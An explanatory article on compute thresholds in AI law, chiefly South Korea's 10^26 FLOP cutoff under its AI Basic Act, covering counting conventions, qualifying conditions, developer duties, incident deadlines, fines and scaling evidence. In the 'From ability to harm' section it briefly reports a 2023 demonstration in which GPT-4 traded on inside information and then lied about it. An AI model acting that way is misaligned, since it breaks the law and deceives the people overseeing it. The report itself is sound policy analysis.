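# Compute thresholds in AI regulation: South Korea's 10^26 FLOP cutoff and how such cutoffs are set

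## What a compute threshold is

A compute threshold is a legal rule under which requirements apply to an AI model, or to the company developing it, once the computation used to train the model reaches a set amount. South Korea's rule, under its AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets the cutoff at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union and California also use compute thresholds to identify the most advanced AI models.

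Lawmakers care about what a model can do, such as helping someone break into a computer system, and about the harm that might follow, but nobody can measure either directly. Developers can count the computation, or "compute", used to train a model, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Regulators therefore use training compute as a proxy for capability and risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using such thresholds but calls training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

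### Parameters, tokens and training

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the user's input. Software splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and turns them into numbers the model can process. Training is the search for parameter values that make the procedure give good answers. The software starts with more or less arbitrary values. It runs the procedure on a passage of text, compares the output with what the text actually contains, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this with more text.

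A toy model might have two parameters, which start at 0.15 and 0.2. It only scores how likely the token "rain" is to come next, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The training text contains the phrase "heavy rain", and the software represents "heavy" by the numbers 2 and 1. The model multiplies each number by its parameter and adds the results, which gives a score of 0.5. The right score was 1, because "rain" does come next. The software then raises each parameter in proportion to the shortfall and to the number that the parameter multiplied. It scales each change down by a step size, here 0.1, so that one example does not change the model too much.

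| Step | Arithmetic | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the score | 0.15 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 | 3 |
| Find the shortfall | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Scale it by the step size | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1 |
| Correct the first parameter | 0.15 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25 | 2 |
| Correct the second parameter | 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 | 2 |

With the corrected parameters, the score becomes 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, so one round of training has halved the error using nine operations. Training on a thousand tokens of text would take about 9,000 operations. If the toy model had four parameters instead of two, each round would take 17 operations, nearly double. The number of operations grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and the formulas for real models use the same multiplication.

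Real models score every token in their vocabulary and pass the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, but this work still consists of additions and multiplications, so a single count can describe the whole computation. Training a model with a hundred billion parameters on ten trillion tokens involves 10^24 pairings of a parameter with a token, and each pairing requires several operations.

A model's size is different from its training compute. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ tenfold in training compute if one learned from ten times as much text. Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Annex XIII* of the EU's AI Act lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set "measured through tokens", and the computation used for training as separate criteria.

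Once training ends, the parameters stop changing, and the toy model needs only the three operations in the top row of the table to answer a user. This operating compute, also called inference compute, does not count towards a threshold on training. Developers usually train in stages, with one very large run first and then post-training, which includes fine-tuning on narrower material. Where a law refers to "cumulative" compute, it means the total across these stages. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's statute explicitly counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

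### What counts as one operation

The unit in most of these laws is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic step on floating-point numbers, the form in which computers usually handle decimals, so the round of training in the table took nine FLOP. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act describes a floating-point number as an integer of fixed precision "scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". In base ten, 0.35 would be the integer 35 scaled by 10^−2, though computers generally use base two.

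Conventions for counting operations have varied. Higham (2023) recounts that a flop originally meant a multiplication and an addition together, and that counting them as two flops became standard only after a textbook changed its definition in 1989. The older convention would roughly halve the figure for a training run. Netlib's slide *Terms* counts an addition or a multiplication as one flop, a division or a square root as four, and a logarithm as eight. The EU definition also covers any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers, meaning the storing of a value, which the usual convention leaves out. California's threshold covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer there could not avoid it by training with whole numbers. Heim and Koessler also prefer to refer to operations in general, because AI training mostly uses floating-point arithmetic today but may not always.

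Thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so a factor of two matters less than it might seem. The exponent, 26 in 10^26, is the number of tens multiplied together, and raising it by one makes the result ten times larger. South Korea's 10^26 is therefore ten times the EU's 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has reached five times the EU figure but only half the Korean one. Powers of ten are multiplied by adding their exponents and divided by subtracting them.

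### A total, not a speed

FLOP, a total number of operations, differs from FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip or a cluster (a group of chips working together). Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds). Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 such chips running for a week, or 10,000 running for about a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips in real training runs do not keep up their full rated speed.

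Several English accounts of the Korean law mistake the cutoff, a total number of operations, for a rate per second. The Ministry of Science and ICT made this error in the English text of its 12 November 2025 announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, which puts the cutoff at 10^26 floating-point operations "per second". The announcement's attachment correctly omits "per second". Lee (2026) repeats the error in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and defines FLOPs in a footnote as a measure of calculations performed in one second. Min also repeats the error in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals.

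The draft decree's wording makes it fairly clear that the threshold measures the total computation used over a model's training, not computing speed. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives that wording as "cumulative computation used for learning" of at least 10^26 floating-point operations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commerce Department guide for exporters, also describes the figure now in force as training compute.

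If the 10^26 FLOP cutoff were read as a speed, the law would apply to nothing. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a faster successor to the A100. The chip can perform 540,672 operations per tick of its clock, which ticks 1.83 billion times a second, so its top speed is just under 10^15 FLOP/s. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach about 10^20 FLOP/s, a millionth of 10^26.

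- Read correctly, as a total, the Korean cutoff is 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds of work for that cluster. A million seconds is eleven and a half days.
- Read as a speed, the cutoff would require 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 clusters of that size, all running at once. That is a hundred billion chips, or about a dozen for every person alive.

The threshold counts the total operations used in training, so a developer with a large data centre can cross it in a fortnight. A company that mistook it for a limit on computing speed would think no developer could ever cross it, and would conclude that it had no safety duties. Developers also can't avoid the rule by training more slowly, as they could if the law measured speed. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take ten times as long to do the same training, about 116 days at full speed, but the total and the legal result would be the same.

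The abbreviation causes some of the confusion between total computation and speed. In writing about AI, "FLOPs" can mean either the plural of FLOP or the rate per second, and some engineers distinguish "FLOPs" from "FLOPS" only by the case of the last letter. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs"*, proposes FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the speed. One commenter there doubted that the ambiguity caused much confusion. Another gave the example of someone who had compared the compute used to train GPT-3, an early large language model, with the speed of the human brain, as if the two were the same kind of quantity. The correct reading was that training had taken as much computation as a brain performs in around 100 days. A third commenter, who had published measurements of training compute, reported that readers often mistook them for speeds, and suspected that the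 abbreviation was less of a problem than people not knowing what it measured. Anyone drafting a rule can avoid the problem by writing "operations in total".

AI regulation also uses thresholds for computing speed, which is one reason the error is easy to miss. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, set a threshold for the total compute used in training, but it also required reporting of computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler point out that this type of requirement applies to anyone who owns the equipment, whatever they use it for.

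### What happens when a model crosses the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training compute, with a value, such as 10^26 FLOP. Whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny than whoever does not. A legislator has to choose the quantity, the value and the consequence. Thresholds are much older than AI, and other areas of law use them. In US banking law, the quantity is a bank's total assets, the value is $250 billion, and the consequence is closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms face extra scrutiny at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A threshold can also serve mainly to exempt people, as in US wage law, where businesses with less than $500,000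 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties.

All of these thresholds impose duties but leave the activity lawful. A bank, for example, may grow past $250 billion. But Bommasani and colleagues also cite a prohibition, the US limit on lead in children's products of 100 parts per million in any accessible part. This does not quite fit their own definition, in which the consequence is "more scrutiny". A limit on the concentration of a substance can also serve either kind of rule. Heim and Koessler describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level, and carries out a more thorough assessment only if it has.

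Compute thresholds in current law lead to extra duties for developers without banning the model. In the EU, under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model above the threshold "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", so the regulator can treat it as posing systemic risk without testing it first. The provider must then, among other things, notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may still sell it. California mainly requires publication. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, developers that pass the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model. Developers that pass only the compute threshold have lighter publication duties. South Korea's cutoff also leads to duties to assess and manage risk, and a model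 that reaches it remains legal.

How much error is acceptable in a threshold depends on what crossing it triggers. Most risks rise gradually, as Bommasani and colleagues note, but a threshold takes effect at a single point, so a model just under 10^26 FLOP escapes duties that an almost identical model just over it must meet. If crossing the threshold triggers a report and a round of testing, the developer of a harmless model loses time and money. If it triggered a ban, the public would lose the model because of a number that doesn't directly measure danger. Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the proxy, the less expensive and easier to reverse the requirements based on it should be.

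## The South Korean rule: which AI it covers and what operators must do

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to manage the risks of AI trained with a very large amount of computation. The Enforcement Decree, a presidential order that fills in the Act's details, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds two other conditions. The details of what companies must do to manage the risks are in a ministerial notice, which was still a draft in August 2026, and in guidelines that have no legal force.

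### From the Act to the guidelines

The government promulgated the Act in January 2025 and gave companies a year to prepare, but they had much less time to study the detailed rules. The Ministry of Science and ICT announced a draft enforcement decree in November 2025 and took comments until 22 December, as Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the government promulgated the final decree on 21 January 2026. Both the decree and the Act took effect the next day.

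| Text | What it settles for Article 32 | Binding? | Date | Official name or number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | The safety duties | Yes | Promulgated 21 January 2025, in force 22 January 2026 | Law No. 20676, amended by Law No. 21311 |
| Enforcement Decree | The conditions that bring AI under the duties | Yes | Promulgated 21 January 2026, in force 22 January 2026 | Decree No. 36053 |
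| Safety Notice | How to carry out the duties, including incident reports | Yes, once adopted | Draft open for comment in August 2026 | 인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시 |
| Guidelines | The ministry's reading of the duties | No | In use since early 2026 | On the AI Basic Act Help Desk website |

Only the Korean texts of the Act and decree are binding, and the Ministry of Government Legislation publishes them online in its National Law Information Center. English sources cover different versions of the Act. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, follows the Act as first enacted. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists the articles of the amended Act in English. "Framework Act" and "Basic Act" refer to the same law, though CSET's translator notes that "Basic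 Act" translates the Korean title more literally.

Article 32(3) leaves the methods of compliance to the Safety Notice. The fullest English account of the draft notice is *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), filed on 24 August by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. BSA asks the ministry not to adopt the notice until a working group has finished reviewing the Act. The title of the Korean version, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), includes the draft's official name, which is useful for finding the text itself.

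The draft Notice would mainly give existing guidance legal force, rather than change its content. The ministry's guidelines already contain the same deadlines for reporting incidents, but Eichen, in an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the guidelines as "interpretive rather than legally binding". BSA also complains that the draft does not explain how it fits with the guidelines, so a company might not know which one governs where they differ.

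Amendments to the decree due in July 2026 appear not to have changed any of this. The ministry published a draft of them on 21 May. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, lists changes on support for people who have difficulty using AI, public procurement, subsidies, a venture capital fund and AI research institutes. None of the changes it lists concerns Article 32. A month after the amendments were due to take effect, BSA still gave the threshold as "currently 10^26 FLOPs", with the same two conditions.

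### The three conditions

A news report of 14 November 2026, 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, sets out the test in the decree:

- **Compute:** the cumulative computation used in training is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- **Technology:** the AI uses the most advanced AI technology.
- **Risk:** the AI may have wide and serious effects on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

Only the compute condition has a number. A developer can estimate in advance whether a planned training run will reach 10^26 FLOP, but whether its technology counts as "most advanced" depends on what everyone else has built. A model could meet the technology condition at release and arguably stop meeting it two years later, when better models are common. The three conditions don't specify whether its developer could then drop the safety duties.

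The risk condition resembles the Act's definition of high-impact AI, a separate category for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring. CSET translates that definition as covering AI with the potential to "significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights". The risk condition adds that the effects must be widespread, so it seems to be aimed at models whose failure or misuse could hurt people in many places. A model that might give bad advice to a single hospital could still count as high-impact AI.

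Most accounts agree that the rule covers only AI that meets all three conditions. 김, Eichen and the news site Digital Today all state this directly. The drafting history supports them, because the compute figure was never meant to be enough alone. According to Chambers, the draft decree of November 2025 covered a system that reached 10^26 FLOP "and" met criteria that the minister would publish, taking account of the state of AI technology and the degree of risk.

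BSA's filing is less consistent. On the second page, BSA describes Article 32 as governing AI that fulfils "all of the following conditions" and lists the same three. On the next page, it writes that "any AI that is trained above the cumulative compute threshold" will be in scope, and presents this as something it has already pointed out, though its earlier description included all three conditions. The sentence is part of a warning that routine fine-tuning might bring a company under Article 32, a risk that looks larger if compute alone is enough. Leaving out the other two conditions was probably a slip, since the filing's own footnote on Article 32 repeats all three and BSA never argues for dropping any.

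Two invented models show how much depends on the reading.

- A weather agency trains a forecasting model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute alone were enough, the agency would owe the full set of safety duties. If all three conditions must hold, it can argue that a weather model poses no wide and serious risk, and it may owe nothing.
- A company trains a highly capable model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model turns out to be good at breaking into computer systems. It falls outside Article 32 on either reading, because it misses the compute figure by a tenth.

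A model above 10^26 FLOP is covered only if it also meets the other two conditions, so the rule applies to fewer models than the compute figure suggests. Models below the cutoff are excluded however dangerous they are. A developer above it has to judge whether its own model meets the other conditions, which is awkward. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles includes a procedure for confirming whether AI is high-impact (Article 33) but no equivalent for Article 32. The developer can ask the ministry's help desk. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the desk helps companies determine whether their systems fall within the law.

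It is also unclear whether the developer should assess the model itself or a system, meaning a product built around one or more models, such as a translation app. BSA objects that neither the Act nor the draft Notice makes clear which one Article 32 covers, and points out that one language model can end up in hundreds of systems. The draft decree referred to an "AI system", which, read literally, could mean a separate risk assessment for each product, even though the products share a single training run. BSA wants the duties attached to the model. That makes sense for the compute condition, since training compute is a property of the model. The risk condition is harder to assess that way, because the harm a model can do depends partly on what a product lets it do, for example whether it can send emails or move money.

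### Whether any model qualifies

Jie reported in January 2026 that the government believed no existing model, "either in Korea or abroad", met the criteria when the Act took effect. This judgement was about the criteria as a whole, so some model may have already passed 10^26 FLOP but, in the government's view, fallen short on technology or risk.

That view applied to the models of January 2026, and the most capable models have changed a good deal since then. BSA's August filing and 김's November report both describe the rule in detail, but neither names a model that qualifies. A developer with a new model above 10^26 FLOP therefore can't rely on the January statement. It would have to apply the three conditions to its own model, with no published case for comparison on the two that have no numerical threshold.

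Officials presented the Act's safety duties as a world first, but by their own account the duties applied to nobody on the day they took effect. In Jie's report, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, said the law had passed because the country needed a foundation for further discussion, not because it was perfect. On that view, Article 32 was meant for later models.

### What a developer must do

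The Act applies to AI business operators, which Eichen describes as any entity doing business related to the AI industry. It divides them into developers, who build AI and provide it to others, and AI-using operators, who offer products or services based on a developer's AI. The Article 32 duties apply to the developer who trained the AI, though a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may become subject to them. A shop that puts an existing chatbot on its website does not have these duties, regardless of how much computation went into the model.

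김 and BSA give similar accounts of the three main duties in Article 32. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage from development to operation. It must set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Most of the practical detail comes from the guidelines, as summarised by Eichen.

**Identifying risks.** The developer looks for errors, bias, security weaknesses, possible misuse and what the guidelines call systemic risks. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team testing, in which testers try to make the AI do harm. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model might have specialists try to make it produce instructions for a cyberattack, and record which attempts succeed.

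The developer then judges each risk by factors such as severity, likelihood, frequency and how manageable it is. The assessors should come from several disciplines and be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. The guidelines call for the developer to document its assessments and update them every quarter.

To reduce the risks, the developer ranks them, chooses a remedy for each and has managers approve the plan, with stricter approval for greater risks. It then repeats the assessment to check that the remedies worked. If the testers in the example had found a way to extract attack instructions, the developer would have to fix the weakness and let them try again.

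To prepare for safety incidents, the developer defines what counts as one, watches for early signs, appoints an independent response team and trains staff in the procedure.

Developers must submit the results within three months of determining whether their AI meets the Article 32 criteria. They must submit again within a month if a modification increases the risk or they discover new risks. The first deadline seems weak because it depends on the developer's own determination. A company might delay it by putting off deciding whether its model used "the most advanced" technology, at least until the ministry looked into it.

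### Reporting a safety incident

Article 8(3) of the draft Notice requires three reports to the ministry after an incident. According to BSA, the developer must report the incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A report on the developer's initial response is due within 7 days of that first report, and a report on the outcome within 15 days. The outcome report must cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a repeat.

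Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on 3 May that its model has leaked users' medical records. It must send the first report by 9 a.m. on 4 May. If it sends the report at that deadline, the response report is due by 11 May and the final report by 19 May, because both later deadlines are counted from the first report.

These deadlines were still a proposal when BSA commented on them in August. In a mid-November account of the Korean duties, 김 cites the Act and the decree but does not mention a notice. Until the ministry adopts a notice, the deadlines are only as binding as the guidelines.

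Among other objections to the proposal, BSA argues that 24 hours is far stricter than the rules elsewhere, and cites 15 days as the usual limit in both the EU and California. But the Korean deadline is for a notice that something has happened, and the explanation of causes comes more than two weeks later. California also has a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as BSA acknowledges in a footnote. The EU deadlines in the same footnote are for "high-risk AI systems", a category the EU defines mainly by use, so they are not directly comparable to a deadline for models regulated because of their training compute.

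The complaint about definitions is stronger. The draft defines a safety incident partly as a case in which a risk "is actually realized" because of a malfunction or similar cause. It defines risk by the likelihood and possible severity of harm to someone's life, body or fundamental rights, but sets no minimum severity. BSA notes that fundamental rights under South Korea's constitution include privacy, property and the protection of honour. A malfunctioning chatbot that wrongly told one user that a neighbour had a criminal record could therefore cause a reportable incident. The guidelines are narrower. In Eichen's summary, they define incidents as events with "significant impact", a qualification missing from the part of the draft about realised risks.

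BSA adds that a broad definition could give developers a reason to look for fewer risks, since they would have to report every risk that comes true. It proposes limiting reports to specified harms such as death, serious physical injury or major property damage. That would be easier to apply, but it could leave out the medical records in the example above, since nobody was injured and nothing was destroyed.

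The draft also doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. It refers only to "becoming aware", but a developer might suspect an incident on Monday, think it likely on Tuesday and confirm it on Thursday. BSA wants the 24 hours to start at confirmation. Developers would then avoid reporting false alarms, but a slow investigation would delay the ministry's first warning, and providing that warning is presumably the main purpose of a 24-hour report.

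### High-performance AI and high-impact AI

English accounts often call the AI covered by Article 32 high-performance AI. It is easy to confuse with high-impact AI, which a different part of the Act covers. Whether AI counts as high-performance depends on how its developer trained it and how dangerous it could be, while high-impact AI is defined by its use, regardless of training compute.

The Act lists ten areas of use, which in CSET's translation are energy supply, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions affecting the public, and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree. Under the ministry's guidelines, the AI must both be used in one of these areas and be capable of a significant effect on life,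 safety or basic rights.

정 (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, uses hiring to illustrate this in the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. Software that corrects spelling in job applications works in a listed area but only assists a person. Software that scores and ranks the applicants may in effect decide who is rejected. Having a manager approve the result does not necessarily help the company, 정 argues, because if the manager simply copies the AI's ranking, the manager's signature will hardly show that a human made the decision.

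The two categories can apply separately or together:

- **High-performance only.** A developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It is among the most advanced in the world and could help criminals attack computer networks on a large scale. Its customers use it to write software. The developer owes the Article 32 duties, but nobody is using the model in a listed area.
- **High-impact only.** A small firm trains a model with 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, to rank job applicants, and recruiters follow its rankings. Article 32 does not apply. The duties for high-impact AI do.
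- **Both.** A bank builds the large general-purpose model into a system that decides loan applications. The model's developer still owes the Article 32 duties, and the lending system is high-impact AI.

| | High-performance AI | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Article 32 | Articles 33 to 35 |
| What decides it | Training compute, technology and wide, serious risk | Use in a listed area and the significance of the effect |
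| Who has duties | Mainly the developer who trained it | Developers and companies that use it in their services |
| What they must do | Manage risks, handle incidents, submit results to the minister | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human supervision, keep records |
| Ministry ruling on status | No dedicated procedure | On request under Article 33 |

정 stresses that a company must check for itself whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. The company can then ask the ministry for confirmation, but Eichen notes that the answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court.

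This is the more pressing category for most companies. The ministry's help desk received 461 online queries up to September 2026, according to the newspaper report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 concerned the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output, and 117 concerned whether something was high-impact AI. That leaves 132 for everything else in the Act, including Article 32.

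In January the government told reporters that no service in South Korea was yet high-impact AI, and according to Jie it had in mind fully automated systems such as self-driving cars at level 4 or above, which can drive without human help under set conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the hiring example unless recruiters everywhere review the rankings properly. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that a lawyer raised another doubt at a seminar in November. A bank that screens loans with AI it built itself could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so is not an AI business operator. Applicants might then have no right to know that a machine had refused them. The lawyer wanted the law clarified to rule out this reading.

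The government had begun revising its guideline on high-impact AI by September, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). A law professor quoted by 조 thought the criteria should be in a binding law or decree rather than a guideline or notice, because companies need to be able to predict them. The same argument could apply to the technology and risk conditions in Article 32, where all of an operator's duties may depend on a phrase like "most advanced".

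### Foreign companies and domestic representatives

The Act covers activities abroad that affect South Korea's market or users, according to a Chambers guide to the country's AI law. A developer that trains a model in the United States and sells access to it in Seoul is therefore covered. Article 4(2) exempts national defence and security, according to an analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university.

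A foreign operator with no address or office in South Korea may also have to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in the country that deals with the ministry on its behalf. The International Trade Administration lists the figures that trigger this requirement, and reaching any one of them is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
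- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

The requirement to appoint a representative may also apply to a smaller company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order. According to Chambers, the law treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own.

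These figures determine only whether a company needs a representative, not whether Article 32 applies to its AI. Most companies able to pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP probably exceed at least one of them, but a new laboratory that relies on investors' money might not. It could train a model that meets all three conditions, offer it to a few thousand Korean users and have to meet all the safety duties, without anyone in the country for the ministry to contact.

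### Fines and the grace period

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation of the Act that it discovers itself or learns of from a report or complaint. If it confirms the violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it, according to Chambers. Jie reports that the ministry fines a company only if the company ignores such an order, and that the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300).

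The fine is trivial for the companies Article 32 is aimed at, and is unlikely by itself to persuade any of them to set up an independent risk team. A foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the threshold for having to appoint a representative, would lose 0.003 per cent of that revenue to the maximum fine. An order to stop could cost it far more if it had to withdraw a product from the Korean market. A public finding that a leading developer had neglected safety might also hurt that developer.

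Even this enforcement is mostly on hold for now. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it would focus on advice and hold back from investigations and fines. The International Trade Administration describes an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, and 정 notes that the government has deferred only the sanctions. Eichen points out that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during the grace period.

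The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. According to Jie, officials told reporters at the outset that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. If a developer is planning a large training run now, the ministry may be able to investigate and fine it by the time the model is ready.

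## Deciding whether compute should be the trigger

Using 10^26 FLOP to train a model harms nobody. The case for regulating the developer at that point anyway has five premises:

- models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable;
- more capable models can do more harm;
- developers can estimate compute before training starts;
- compute has a single unit, and outsiders can partly check the figure;
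- large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold burdens only a few rich developers.

Heim and Koessler made this case in 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes much the same case, but the two are not independent because Heim worked on both. Both conclude that compute should be a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and that the findings should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

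### Scaling laws

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. Loss summarises errors like the toy model's shortfall of 0.5 on the word "rain" over a lot of text, preferably text that the model has not trained on.

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss, a measure of its error, falls as training compute grows. The usual form is a power law, loss = a × C^(−b), where C is the compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, which is about 11 per cent if b is 0.05. A model with a loss of 3 at 10^23 FLOP would then have a loss of about 2.67 at 10^24 FLOP, 2.38 at 10^25 and 2.12 at 10^26. The developer also has to enlarge the model and its training text together, because enlarging only one brings diminishing returns.

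The pattern is regular enough for companies to plan by. Pistillo and colleagues report that a power law OpenAI fitted to smaller models predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

But regulators worry about abilities, which improve less smoothly than loss. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores jumped well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right only 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5). At 70 per cent per digit, this rises to 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent, to 59 per cent. Steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a jump on a test that marks only whole answers.

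Even if that explanation is right, it doesn't help a regulator much. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters. For example, a program for breaking into a bank's computers either works or doesn't. Developers can therefore forecast their next model's average error fairly well, but not everything it will be able to do. Heim and Koessler add that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, though on some of these tasks still larger models recovered.

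### What newer studies add

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best recent support for the first premise. It compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For models from the same developer and period, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that got half the questions right would get about 69 per cent right with ten times the compute.

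Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the best models, but for only 32 per cent of the variation across all 809 models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which far outweighed any differences in method. Below the frontier, developers' techniques mattered much more, and some small models did far better than their compute would suggest. The evidence therefore supports a threshold near the frontier better than a low one.

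Simple comparisons of compute and ability can also overstate the effect of compute when they mix old and new training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. The paper still finds that ability clearly rises with compute. Mertens and colleagues account for the problem by comparing models from the same period.

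In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how well a model with a given amount of compute can perform after developers have refined it. They collected scores for about 7,000 model versions on six tests and estimated, for each level of compute, the score that only the top 2 per cent would beat. On four of the tests, a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones well. In mathematics, the best attainable score for the same compute kept rising.

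This ceiling is more useful than an average as a first filter, because the regulator wants to know what somebody could get a model to do. But the mathematics result suggests that a fixed threshold would leave out models that keep getting better at mathematics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this kind of progress the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules. Both MMLU-Pro and the six tests measure general ability, so anyone who uses these results to justify a safety threshold is assuming that skill at hacking or weapons design grows similarly.

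### From ability to harm

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why a more capable model may be more dangerous. Many abilities have both good and bad uses, so a model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful to attackers as well as security teams. People also rely more on capable models, so a failure does more damage. Pistillo and colleagues add that developers may not notice a dangerous ability before release. They cite a 2023 demonstration in which GPT-4 traded on inside information and then lied about it, although nobody had instructed it to.

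Greater capability may also reduce risk, because more capable models may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler concede in a footnote that nobody can yet say whether this effect is larger than the added risk. Harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. For example, a model that finds software flaws does less harm if hospitals patch their computers before attackers get hold of it.

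Compute is therefore three steps away from the risk that the law is meant to address. Compute tracks loss, loss tracks ability, and ability tracks risk. Suppose the correlations at these steps were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. If compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.43 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6). The figures are invented, but they show how compute can be a crude proxy for risk even when the correlation at each step is good.

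### Early, countable and partly checkable

Compute is a crude measure, so the case for using it rests largely on its practical advantages. The main one is that a developer can work out the compute for a run before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of training data, and has to do so anyway to book the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that waiting until a model's abilities are known is untenable, because someone might steal the model or the harm might occur first. A regulator that wants strong security during training needs a trigger that works before training. Rules about training data also need an early trigger, because a developer can hardly follow them if it learns only after release that they applied.

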